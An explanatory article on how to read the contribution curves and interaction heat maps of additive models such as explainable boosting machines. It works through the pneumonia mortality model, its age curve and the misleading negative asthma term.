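# How to read contribution curves and interaction heat maps in additive models

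## What the curves and heat maps show

An additive model makes a prediction by starting from a constant and adding one number for each feature, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Statisticians call these models generalized additive models, or GAMs, and Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani had published applications of them by 1987. Because each number depends only on that feature's value, the whole model can be drawn as one curve per feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and the number it adds or subtracts on the vertical axis. Some additive models also include numbers that depend on two features together. These are shown in a heat map, a grid in which colour represents the number.

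Contribution curves and interaction heat maps appeal most where someone has to vet a prediction rule before relying on it, as in medicine, lending or the courts. A curve's overall trend is usually clear. The details are harder to interpret because the vertical axis is in log odds, which few people think in, and because the zero line is easy to misread. Heat maps are harder still, because two models that make identical predictions can have quite different heat maps.

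### The formula

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the additive model is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The outcome y equals 1 if the event happens (the patient dies, the borrower defaults) and 0 if it does not. E[y] is the expected value of y, which for a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of the event. The x's are the m features. Each f takes the value of one feature, such as a patient's age, and returns that feature's contribution, which can be positive or negative. A plot of f over all ages is the contribution curve for age, which many papers call a shape function. β₀ is the baseline, which is the same for everyone. The link function, g, converts a probability to a scale on which it makes sense to add contributions. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is log odds.

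Logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for such outcomes, is the special case in which every f is a straight line. An additive model lets the line bend wherever the data call for it. It still cannot express one thing, however freely the curves bend: an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another. If cancer matters more in the young than in the old, no age curve plus cancer curve will reproduce that. The GA2M, an additive model with selected pairs, has an extra sum for the purpose:

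g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand sum runs over all the features, and the right-hand sum runs over the chosen pairs. Each fᵢⱼ takes two feature values and returns one number, which sets the colour of one cell in that pair's heat map. Software can fit terms of three or more features, but a flat page can't show them in full.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used way of fitting a GA2M. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced it along with Microsoft's open-source Python package of the same name. The algorithm starts with a very small decision tree that can use only one feature. The tree splits the patients into groups, such as those under and over some age, and moves each group's prediction slightly towards that group's outcomes. The next tree does the same with the next feature, working on the error that remains. The algorithm cycles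 through the features many times, in steps so small that the order of the features hardly matters. The age curve is the sum of all the trees for age, which is why such curves have steps and corners. The software repeats the fit on many random subsamples of the data and averages the results, a technique called bagging. After fitting the single features, the algorithm ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and fits heat maps for the best of them.

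The trained model is a set of lookup tables. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes how the software makes a prediction: it finds the patient's entry in each table, adds the entries up and converts the total to a probability. The curves and heat maps plot these tables, so they show exactly how the model computes its predictions, but not necessarily how the world works.

### The pneumonia model

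In the best-known example, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a GA2M to 1990s records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The aim was to predict the probability of death, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Each record has 46 features, including history (age, asthma, cancer), bedside measurements (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate), blood tests and chest X-ray findings.

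The finished model has 56 terms, with a curve for each of the 46 features and a heat map for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues chose the number of pairs by cross-validation, trying different numbers and checking each on data left out of the fit.

The models were trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The GA2M scored 0.857 and the additive model without pairs scored 0.854. Both scored higher than LogitBoost (0.849) and random forests (0.846), whose inner workings can't be drawn, and logistic regression (0.843).

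These gaps are small, as Caruana and colleagues acknowledge. They report no margins of error, and a test set of that size would contain only about 470 deaths, so the exact order of the closest methods should not be given much weight. But the comparison shows no sign that a model designed to be plotted lost accuracy. For the logistic regression, medical experts had cut each continuous feature into ranges (age into ten of them). When Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to the same ranges, it lost about 0.01 of AUC, which was most of its lead over logistic regression, whereas adding ten heat maps had gained it 0.003. Much of the lead therefore seems to have come from the freely shaped curves, which picked up detail that the experts' ranges smoothed over.

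AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. A model could rank them well and still overestimate every probability, so the probabilities behind the plots may be wrong even when the AUC is good.

### Log odds, odds and probability

Probabilities do not add. If two features could each contribute +0.6 to a probability, a patient with both would have a probability of 1.2, which is InterpretML's *What the FAQ*'s own illustration of the problem. Log odds avoid it. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). At p = 0.10 the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, ln(1/9) = −2.197. Even odds, p = 0.50, have log odds of zero, and the scale runs without limit in both directions, so any sum of contributions corresponds to some probability between 0 and 1. To go back from a total s to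 a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Caruana and colleagues use −2.197 as the baseline in their explanation because the death rate was close to one in ten. The exact rate of 10.86% would give a baseline of −2.105. They call each contribution a risk score. For age, the contribution ranges from −0.27 in the youngest patients to about +0.35 in the oldest. The table starts from a probability of 0.10 or 0.50 and adds one contribution.

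| Starting probability | Contribution | New log odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 0.136 |
| 0.10 | −0.27 | −2.467 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | +1.00 | −1.197 | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | +0.35 | +0.350 | 0.587 |
| 0.50 | +1.00 | +1.000 | 0.731 |

A contribution of +0.35 log-odds raises the predicted probability by 3.6 percentage points for a patient who starts at 10% and by 8.7 points for one who starts at 50%. The vertical axis of a contribution curve can't show percentages because the change in probability depends on everything else about the patient, and the curve covers only one feature.

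The difference between two points on a curve corresponds to a fixed odds ratio. Suppose two patients are alike in everything but age, with the younger at −0.27 on the age curve and the older at +0.35. The baseline and all the other contributions are the same for both, so their totals differ by 0.62 in log odds. Since exp(0.62) is about 1.86, the older patient's odds of dying are about 1.86 times the younger one's. This ratio is the same whether the two are otherwise healthy or very ill. An increase of one full point on the axis multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

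Having 1.86 times the odds does not mean being 1.86 times as likely, because odds ratios and probability ratios are close only when the event is rare. With the other contributions at zero, the probabilities are 0.136 and 0.078, a ratio of 1.74. For a pair of much sicker patients, whose other contributions bring them to even odds, the probabilities are 0.587 and 0.433, a ratio of 1.36.

Besides the 1.86, a full comparison of the two patients has to include the difference between their cells in the pneumonia model's heat maps that involve age, one of which pairs it with cancer. "Alike in everything but age" also describes a comparison inside the model. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features and retraining the model would change the curves of the features that stayed, because features are correlated. In the extreme case, called concurvity, other curves together can imitate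 one feature's curve, and it is impossible to tell from the data which of them the effect should be assigned to.

### What zero means

Raising the whole age curve by one point and lowering the baseline by one point leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the shape of a curve, and its height has to be set by convention, usually by centring. Caruana and colleagues shift each term until its average over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to compensate.

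Zero on a centred curve is thus the average contribution of that feature among those patients. It does not mean that a patient has no risk or that the feature has no effect. A patient with zeros on every term still has the risk that the baseline implies. The age curve crosses zero at about 70, which is unsurprising because most of the patients were between 60 and 90. A 70-year-old gets nothing added for age, but still has about 1.3 times the odds of an otherwise identical 40-year-old, whose age contribution is −0.27.

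The effect of centring is easiest to see with a yes-or-no feature. Suppose a disease raises the log odds of death by 1. In a hospital where one patient in ten has it, centring puts patients with the disease at +0.9 and the others at −0.1. In a hospital where half the patients have it, the values are +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is 1 in both hospitals, but someone comparing heights might conclude that the disease is more dangerous in the first, or that being free of it is more protective in the second. This is a good reason to read a curve by its differences, which don't change with the population in this example.

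Contributions are centred in log odds, so they can average zero and still shift the mean predicted probability. If the baseline probability is 0.10 and a single feature contributes +2 for half the patients and −2 for the other half, their predicted probabilities are 0.451 and 0.015. The mean is about 0.23, more than twice the baseline, because a probability of 0.10 can rise much further than it can fall. To bring the mean prediction back to 0.10, the baseline would have to drop to about −3.41 in log odds, a probability of 0.032.

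Caruana and colleagues say that they set their model's constant so that the average predicted probability equals the observed death rate, and that with every term removed the model would predict that same rate for everybody. Both cannot hold exactly if the terms vary between patients. The difference is trivial for one narrow term. If half the patients are at +0.3 and half at −0.3 on the log-odds scale, a baseline of 0.10 gives a mean of 0.103. With 56 terms added together, the difference could be much larger. It is safer to treat the baseline as the starting point of the sum and to look up the average risk separately. InterpretML has refitted the constant after all the other terms since January 2025, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*.

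### Heat maps and pure interactions

A curve can shift up or down without changing the predictions if the baseline shifts the opposite way. Effects can also move between heat maps and curves, which is more misleading. An age-by-cancer heat map can contain a plain age effect, for example, because the same amount can be added to every cell in an age row and subtracted from the age curve at that age. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2020) points out that effects can move freely between the single-feature terms and the pairs while the predictions stay the same, so "contradictory" models represent the same function.

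A small example shows how. Suppose that two conditions, A and B, are harmless alone but add 1 to the log odds when a patient has both, and that the patients divide equally among the four combinations. One model could leave both curves flat and put everything in the heat map, with 1 in the "both" cell and 0 in the other three. Another could divide the effect up like this:

| A | B | Baseline | Curve for A | Curve for B | Heat map | Total |
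|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| yes | no | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| no | yes | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| no | no | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The totals are identical. In this version the heat map is a pure interaction, because every row and column averages zero and so no effect of A alone or B alone remains. With real data, the average must be weighted by the number of training patients in each cell. InterpretML's documentation for *purify*, a function that moves single-feature effects out of a heat map and into the curves, uses the same criterion, a weighted sum of zero along any row or column.

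Centring alone does not achieve this. Subtracting the overall average of 0.25 from each cell in the version with flat curves leaves +0.75 in one cell and −0.25 in the other three. The grid now averages zero, but the row for patients with A still averages +0.25 and the row for patients without it −0.25. The heat map therefore contains an effect of A that A's flat curve does not show. Caruana and colleagues describe this kind of overall centring for their 2015 model. Their algorithm fits pairs only to what the single-feature curves have left unexplained, which should keep most single-feature effects out of the heat maps, but it does not force the rows and columns to average exactly zero.

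Each cell in a pure heat map is a correction to the two curves, so the joint effect of two features is the sum of the cell and both curves at that point. In the table, the "neither" cell is +0.25 and would have the same warm colour on a plot as the "both" cell. Patients with neither condition are not at raised risk, however, because their total is 0. The two curves subtract too much for these patients, and the +0.25 adds some of it back.

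### What InterpretML draws

Most people now see these curves in plots from InterpretML. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the vertical axis is in log odds, which the software calls logits. When it predicts a quantity, the axis is in that quantity's units, so contributions to a house price are in dollars. Below each curve, a histogram labeled "density" shows how many cases fall in each part of the feature's range.

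That histogram is worth checking before the curve. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, the code for "not measured or assumed normal", and no one has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The heart rate curve still spans that gap. Someone who saw only the curve would think the model had learned that all rates from 40 to 120 were equally safe, but it had no patients in that range to learn from. Caruana and colleagues noticed the gap only because the curve's shape looked odd to them and they went back to the data.

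InterpretML also draws error bars. It fits the model several times on random subsamples, each with 85% of the training data by default, and the bar at each point shows the standard deviation of the fits. A wide bar means that slightly different data would have produced a different curve there, which often happens at the ends of the range, where there are few cases. Caruana and colleagues drew theirs the same way, from 100 rounds of bagging, and call them pseudo-errorbars. The name is justified because bagging tends to understate the true uncertainty, and because a bar of one standard deviation is narrower than the 95% interval that many readers will assume. Resampling also can't reveal a bias that all the subsamples share. If a hospital treated one group of patients more aggressively than the rest, every subsample will contain that pattern, and the bars around it can be narrow.

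The plots omit missing values, or at least did when InterpretML generated the example in its *EBM Internals*, where the software prints a warning about this. The model still has a contribution for "missing" and uses it in its predictions. To see it, a user has to look it up in the term's table or recode missing values as an extreme number, such as −1000, that will show up on the axis. Omitting it from the plots can hide a lot in medical data, because whether a doctor ordered a test is often informative. In the pneumonia model, patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured were at lower risk, probably because doctors do not order that test for people who look well.

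Heat maps show interactions between pairs of features, which EBMs have included by default since January 2021. They are coarser than the curves because the software, by default, divides a feature into at most 1,024 intervals for its curve but at most 64 for a heat map. A sharp jump in a curve may therefore not appear in the heat map.

Other defaults have also changed over the years, which can change the plots. According to the release notes, the default number of subsample fits became 14 in March 2025 (the FAQ page still says eight), and the default number of pairs increased that June. A February 2024 change affected the algorithm itself, which until then had taken the features strictly in turn. It now also takes "greedy" steps, which go to whichever feature promises the largest improvement, and smooths the curves in the early rounds. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the reference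 page for the version that predicts quantities, warns that this may change the learned curves and gives the setting that restores something close to the old behaviour. Two analysts with the same data but different versions of the package may therefore get somewhat different curves, and a small kink that appears in only one of them is weak evidence about the patients.

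## The age curve in the pneumonia model

Age is the first term in the pneumonia model, and Caruana and colleagues examine it more closely than any other. From 18 to about 50 the curve is flat at −0.27. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. After that it levels off, although Caruana and colleagues give the start of the plateau as 85 in some places and 90 in another. Compared with an otherwise identical 70-year-old, an 82-year-old has about 1.22 times the odds of dying and an 86-year-old about 1.42 times. The curve rises by 0.15 in the four years from 82 to 86, compared with 0.20 in the previous twelve.

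The age curve shows what the model adds for age when comparing patients who are otherwise identical. The model has separate terms for cancer, heart failure, kidney failure, the number of other diseases and whether the patient came from a nursing home. Most of these are more common in old age, but the risk that comes with them goes mostly into their own curves. The age curve is therefore probably flatter than a plot of the death rate at each age.

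The plot shows the curve's shape but not its cause. One hypothesis is that the curve adds 0.35 at age 86 because doctors treat the very old less aggressively, but supporting it requires evidence about hospitals from outside the plot.

Even a single value on the curve is easy to misread. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 the age curve from a later pneumonia model and asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old. GPT-4 found the right contribution, 0.29, but converted it directly to a 57.2% probability of death. The paper calls this answer correct, but 0.29 is only one term of the sum. Combined with a starting risk of 10.86%, the death rate in the 2015 data, it gives a probability of about 14%.

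### What the error bars leave out

Each bar on the age curve extends one standard deviation above and below it, calculated across the 100 resampled fits. Caruana and colleagues decided against using the standard error of the mean because they thought it would look unrealistically precise. With 100 fits, standard error bars would be a tenth as long, and running more fits would shrink them further even with no new patient data.

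Each error bar shows the uncertainty in the curve's height at one age, whereas a jump is a difference between two heights. Both heights come from the same 100 fits, and if their errors tend to go up and down together, the difference can vary less than either bar suggests. The plotted bars don't show how much the jump at 67 varies across fits. To measure that, one could subtract the contribution at 66 from the contribution at 68 in each fit and look at the spread of the 100 differences.

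The error bars are probably too short, even as a guide to height. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested intervals from resampled EBM fits on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. They generated 1,000 cases with between 5 and 20 features and refitted the model 250 times. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time contained it 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% with 20.

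The alternative method takes a running average of the trees instead of a sum, so an interval can be calculated from a formula without refitting. In the same simulations, these intervals contained the truth about 95% of the time and were five to seven times as wide. The simulations compared intervals for whole predictions of a numerical outcome, so the same factor may not apply to the pneumonia bars. The new method does not yet cover yes-or-no outcomes such as death. Its theory also assumes that the true curves have no sudden jumps, and whether the true age curve jumps at 67 and 86 is in doubt.

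Better intervals would still not include the uncertainty about which features the effect should be attributed to. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features, one of which is nearly a function of a fourth. A model with the correct three had a test error of 0.528. Replacing that one feature with the fourth gave an error of 0.539, so the two models were almost equally good but attributed the effect to different features. Hospital records contain many possible stand-ins for age, such as the number of other diseases, and refitting the same 46 features 100 times does not show what the age curve would look like with a different set.

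### The jumps at 67 and 86

The curve has a small jump at 67 and another at about 86. Neither would have been visible in the logistic regression, because the medical experts had put ages 64 to 68 in one range and 84 to 88 in another, and everyone within a range got the same contribution from age.

Caruana and colleagues think that the jump at 67 may be real, since the error bars between 65 and 70 are fairly tight. They tentatively attribute it to retirement, which in those days often came at around 65 and may have changed how active people were, what insurance they had and how soon they saw a doctor. Seeing a doctor sooner matters because pneumonia responds well to antibiotics if treatment starts early.

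Retirement explains the jump only loosely. The jump comes two years after age 65, and since people retire at different ages, retirement would fit a gradual rise better than a sharp one. Retirement could also either raise or lower the risk. Someone who loses an employer's insurance may put off seeing a doctor, but someone who has just qualified for Medicare, the US public insurance that starts at 65, may go sooner. None of the 46 features records employment or insurance, so the explanation cannot be tested with these data.

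A more basic problem is sample size. In a group of n patients with death rate p, the standard error of the log odds is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)). At a death rate of 10.86%, the difference between two groups of 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.14. The curve rises by only 0.27 between 50 and 70, and the jump at 67 is only part of that rise. For a jump of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, each side would need about 8,300 patients, but the training set has only 9,847 in total. The error bars can still be narrow, because boosting in small steps pulls every fit towards a similar, conservative shape.

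Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not. They also say the jump may be an artefact, because the bars are larger from 86 onwards, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists.

The 2023 model that GPT-4 described is a partial check. Its curve has a step that ends at 85.5, with a contribution of 0.29, and the contribution is 0.503 from 88.5, so there is again a rise somewhere between 85 and 89. But the ages run from 18 to 106, exactly as in the 2015 data, so these are probably the same patients. If they are, the rise appears in a new fit as well, but nobody has yet looked for it in a new sample of patients.

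Other records give some support to the idea that care changes at particular ages. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to three datasets that span decades of intensive care at a single hospital. They also devised a test for jumps that compares how well the curve fits the observed outcomes with the jump and with a straight line in its place. In the early data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps smoothed out over time, but one at 80 appears in all three datasets. The researchers think changes in the treatment of elderly patients might flatten it.

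A jump that recurs across datasets is much better evidence than one with narrow error bars in a single dataset. Recurrence also makes the explanation offered for the jump at 86 more believable in general. But intensive care patients are a different population, and their risk jumped only at round-number ages, not at 67 or 86.

### Ages above 85

The pneumonia curve drops above age 100, but Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real. Very few patients are 95 or older, and the error bars from 90 to 106 are wide enough to be consistent with constant risk. They therefore suspect mild overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. In a footnote, they give an alternative explanation, that people who reach 100 may belong to a rare, genetically identifiable group who age unusually well.

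The drop is gone in the 2023 model, which puts everyone aged 88.5 to 106 on one flat step. This favours overfitting as the explanation for the drop, but it does not refute the footnote, since a few unusually hardy centenarians would hardly affect a step that wide.

They were more surprised that risk did not seem to increase after 85. They suggest that treatment may work equally well at all ages beyond that, that very old patients may be more likely to die of something else, or that the risk does rise and the model failed to learn it. The later fit gives some support to the last of these:

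| | Caruana and colleagues | Lengerich and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.467 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Age 90 | about +0.35 | +0.503 |
| Difference between 90 and 40 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Odds ratio, 90 against 40 | 1.86 | 2.64 |

The contribution rises by about 0.21 between the early and late eighties, then the curve goes flat. A flat stretch is weak evidence of constant risk. It means the trees rarely split there, which a shortage of patients alone can cause. The same applies at the young end, where both models give everyone from 18 to 50 practically the same contribution. A 20-year-old and a 49-year-old with pneumonia probably do not face equal risk, but few of the patients were that young.

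The table also shows how much an age curve can change between fits. The later model's value is 0.503, with 95% bounds of 0.392 to 0.614, which exclude the 2015 value of about 0.35. The models may differ in software, settings and interaction terms, and any of these could shift some of the age effect to other terms.

### The readmission curve and the vertical scale

Caruana and colleagues also fitted a much larger model to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge. Age matters far less in this model than in the pneumonia model. The curve changes little between ages 2 and 50, rises slowly until 80, and reaches its highest value in old age, +0.03, at 90 and above. That contribution multiplies the odds of readmission by 1.03, which would raise the probability for a patient at the average rate from 8.91% to about 9.16%.

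The two outcomes explain much of the difference. An 85-year-old who has just had a successful hip replacement has no particular reason to return within a month. Hospitals also try not to discharge people who are likely to need readmission, some of the very old die at home, and the model has thousands of more specific features.

The two age curves look similarly important on the page because their vertical axes have different scales. The axis runs from −0.4 to 0.6 for pneumonia and from −0.06 to 0.06 for readmission. The rise from zero to the old-age value takes up 35% of the plot's height for pneumonia and 25% for readmission, although the contribution is almost twelve times as large for pneumonia.

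The same curve can look steep or shallow depending on its vertical axis. The pneumonia age curve has a range of 0.62, which fills 62% of the height in the enlarged plot but 39% in the overview of the model, where all the curves share an axis from −0.4 to 1.2. The shared axis is better for judging how much age matters compared with other features. A fever above 41.5°C, for instance, adds at least one point, well beyond anything on the age curve. The enlarged plot is better for finding jumps, but it makes small ones look more important than they are.

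Stretching the horizontal axis can also reveal details. The readmission data include newborns, who count as readmitted if they need hospital care within 30 days of going home. From birth to two months the contribution is −0.04, larger in magnitude than the +0.03 for the very old. It becomes slightly positive between 3 and 15 months and does not return to that level until about age 45. On an axis from 0 to 100 years, the first two months occupy 1/600 of the width, so the dip is practically invisible. Caruana and colleagues plotted ages 0 to 2 separately to show it.

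The paper explains this by saying that hospitals keep newborns who seem to be at risk. That is plausible, but the paper does not report how many newborns there were, and the readmission model's bars come from only 10 fits.

### Smooth and jagged versions

The traditional way to build an additive model uses splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces, instead of trees. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) describes the two settings that control them. The number of pieces, or basis functions, limits how much a curve can bend. A constant called λ penalises bending, so the curve varies less as λ increases and is nearly straight when λ is large.

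Caruana and colleagues also fitted a spline model to the pneumonia data. Its curve rises with age but lacks the detail of the tree version. They grant that splines have more principled error bars, but they argue that the extra detail in the tree version is probably genuine. The spline model's accuracy was closer to logistic regression's than to the GA2M's, so they conclude that the detail must have improved the predictions.

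The spline plots are little help in judging this, because their vertical axis runs from −4 to 4. On that scale, the tree curve's entire range would take up 8% of the height, and a jump of 0.1 would take up just over 1%, too little for a reader to see even if the spline had learned it.

Accuracy is also a weak argument for the jagged detail. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which Caruana co-wrote, compared methods on the same pneumonia data. Splines had an AUC of 0.852 and an EBM without interactions had 0.853, with a standard deviation of 0.006 over five random splits of the data. Logistic regression had 0.837. A well-tuned spline therefore predicts these deaths about as well as the trees do, without the jagged detail. The jumps could still be real, because a small jump at 67 changes few patients' ranks and would barely affect AUC.

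Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on data for which they knew the true curves. They kept real patients' features, replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known model, and checked which methods recovered that model's curves. Each method tended to find the kind of shape it was built to produce. The tree methods learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175 even when the true curve for blood pressure was a smooth spline, and the spline smoothed away the jumps when the true curve had them.

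Each method's score is its worst result across five kinds of true model, on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. On the pneumonia data, the EBM scored 40.0 and the spline 3.6. Three of the five true models had curves made of steps, which puts a smooth method at a disadvantage, so this gap is less decisive than it looks. Averaged over six datasets, the scores were close, at 38.1 for the EBM and 35.1 for the spline. Splines also extrapolate with too much confidence where there are few patients, which matters at the ends of an age curve.

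The broad rise with age in the pneumonia curve is reliable, since it appears with every method. The jumps at 67 and 86 are good reasons to look at more data, but they are too weak to base a treatment rule on.

Some recent work smooths tree-based curves after fitting to make them easier to read. A model in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) replaces each point on a curve with 60% of its own value plus 20% of each neighbour's, and does this three times. A single sharp jump becomes seven smaller steps, the largest of them 36% of the original. This removes a lot of noise, but it would also spread out a real jump. The model does at least use the smoothed curve for its predictions. In another example from the same work, the display gives a feature a single slope of 1.54, but the predictions come from a hidden EBM that has learned a threshold in that feature, which the display doesn't show.

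## The asthma term: when a negative contribution does not mean protection

The term after age in the pneumonia model records whether a patient has a history of asthma, so it has only two values. A history of asthma makes a negative contribution, which means the model predicts a lower risk of death for these patients than for otherwise identical patients without one. But doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Rich Caruana had seen the same result twenty years earlier, in a project intended to try machine learning on real pneumonia patients.

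### The rule from the 1990s

The project's aim was to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one of the project's two datasets, Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the other, which contains the 14,199 patients later used for the GA2M, the difference was only about 0.02. A third method was less accurate than the networks but produced readable if-then rules. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that this method learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

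The team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a real pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them aggressively as high-risk patients. On this account, the care was so effective that asthma patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The neural network had learned from the same data, so the team assumed it contained the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients or removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the network because nobody could tell what else in it needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have rated them as low risk, which could have led to them being sent home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight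 that the team could set to zero or make positive.

On the larger dataset, this caution reduced accuracy only slightly. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models by the death rate among the patients each model predicted would survive. The rates were within one percentage point of each other. A study would have needed about 450,000 patients on average to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model. The loss was larger on the other dataset, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, found that a neural network predicted best and estimated how using it would affect the cost and quality of care.

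The negative asthma term in the 2015 GA2M does not independently confirm the old rule, because both were probably drawn from the same patients. This time, however, the pattern was visible in a model at least as accurate as the alternatives.

### What the project measured

The 2015 paper states as fact the doctors' explanation that asthma patients with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care, and that this care lowered their risk. In his 2017 account, Caruana is more careful, saying that they were "probably" admitted immediately and "possibly" even to intensive care.

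The original study supports the cautious version. Cooper and colleagues (1997) used records from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, for patients discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. (The 2015 paper dates the data to the 1990s, when the project analysed them.) The outcome is death in hospital within 60 days. The 46 features include asthma, but none records intensive care, the treatment a patient received or how long the patient waited before seeking help. The study therefore measured the association between asthma and survival, but not the faster and more intensive care that doctors offer as the explanation.

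The claim that asthma patients would be at much higher risk outside hospital is also untested here, because every patient in the dataset was in hospital. The project's other dataset, which covers 2,287 people treated at five institutions between 1991 and 1994, does include outpatients. But Cooper and colleagues (2005) predicted a broader outcome, which counted both death and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure as bad results. An asthma patient who went to intensive care for that reason and recovered would have made asthma look more dangerous. The 35 rules that the rule-learning method produced from these data use 22 variables, which do not appear to include asthma. The asthma rule probably came from the inpatient data, although the 1997 paper does not print it.

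Admission decisions could also explain the negative asthma term in inpatient data, even if the treatment did not work. Suppose doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but sent home equally ill people without asthma. The asthma patients in hospital would then include a larger share of mild cases and would die less often, even if everyone received the same care. The model can adjust for severity only as far as its 46 features capture it.

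Record-keeping could have a similar effect. As with heart rate, the database uses the same code for a condition that is absent and a condition that the medical record does not mention. If staff took a less complete history from patients who arrived confused or barely conscious, some of the sickest asthma patients would be in the "no asthma" group. The doctors' explanation may still be the main one, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from these alternatives.

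### Right as a prediction, wrong as an admission rule

If the doctors were right, asthma could be dangerous under every kind of care and still get a negative contribution, as the invented death rates below illustrate.

| | Without asthma | With asthma | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated at home | 12% | 25% | +0.89 |
| Ordinary ward care | 10% | 15% | +0.46 |
| Early intensive care | 5% | 6% | +0.19 |
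| Death rate in the data | 10% | 7.8% | −0.27 |

In this example, everyone without asthma receives ordinary ward care, while 80% of the asthma patients receive early intensive care and 20% receive ordinary care. The asthma patients' death rate is therefore 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.8%. The model has no feature for the type of care, so it learns only from the bottom row, where asthma patients have a log odds of death 0.27 lower than patients without asthma.

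The −0.27 is correct as a prediction. A new asthma patient who arrives at the same hospital and receives its usual care has a 7.8% probability of death. An insurer setting aside money for next year's patients would want this number, and Caruana likewise says that whether the model is right depends on what people use it for.

Choosing whom to admit is a different problem, because the decision changes the care patients receive. Admission cuts an asthma patient's risk of death from 25% to 7.8%, but another patient's only from 12% to 10%. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would start with those with asthma, who benefit most from admission. Of every 100 asthma patients sent home, 25 would die, compared with about 8 under the old practice. The model would underestimate their risk because its predictions reflect the care that asthma patients used to receive.

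Cooper and colleagues (1997) state that using their models to choose between home and hospital requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma patients in the example violate this assumption. More patients or a better algorithm would not fix this, since the model already predicts the bottom row perfectly.

### Lung disease, chest pain and heart disease

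The GA2M also gives negative contributions for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these too, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. In 2017 Caruana added heart disease to these examples. The rule-learning method had not found rules for chest pain or heart disease, so the team learned of those two patterns only from the GA2M. Caruana's later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, also lists an obstructed airway, which may be another name for the lung disease term.

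The chest pain explanation is complicated by a difference in how the sources describe the feature. The 2015 paper calls it "history of chest pain", which suggests a long-standing heart complaint and a patient who already sees doctors regularly. The 1997 tables call it pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself often causes by inflaming the lining of the lungs. A patient with this pain might still seek help sooner, but because of the current illness rather than a long-standing one.

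For lung and heart disease, the feature definitions may be part of the explanation. The 1997 table lists ten diseases, including asthma, chronic lung disease, congestive heart failure and ischaemic heart disease. The next feature is the number of "above disease conditions", from 0 to 10. A patient with asthma therefore has a count one higher than an otherwise identical patient without it. The full effect of asthma in the model is the asthma term plus one step on the count curve, which rises slowly over the first few diseases.

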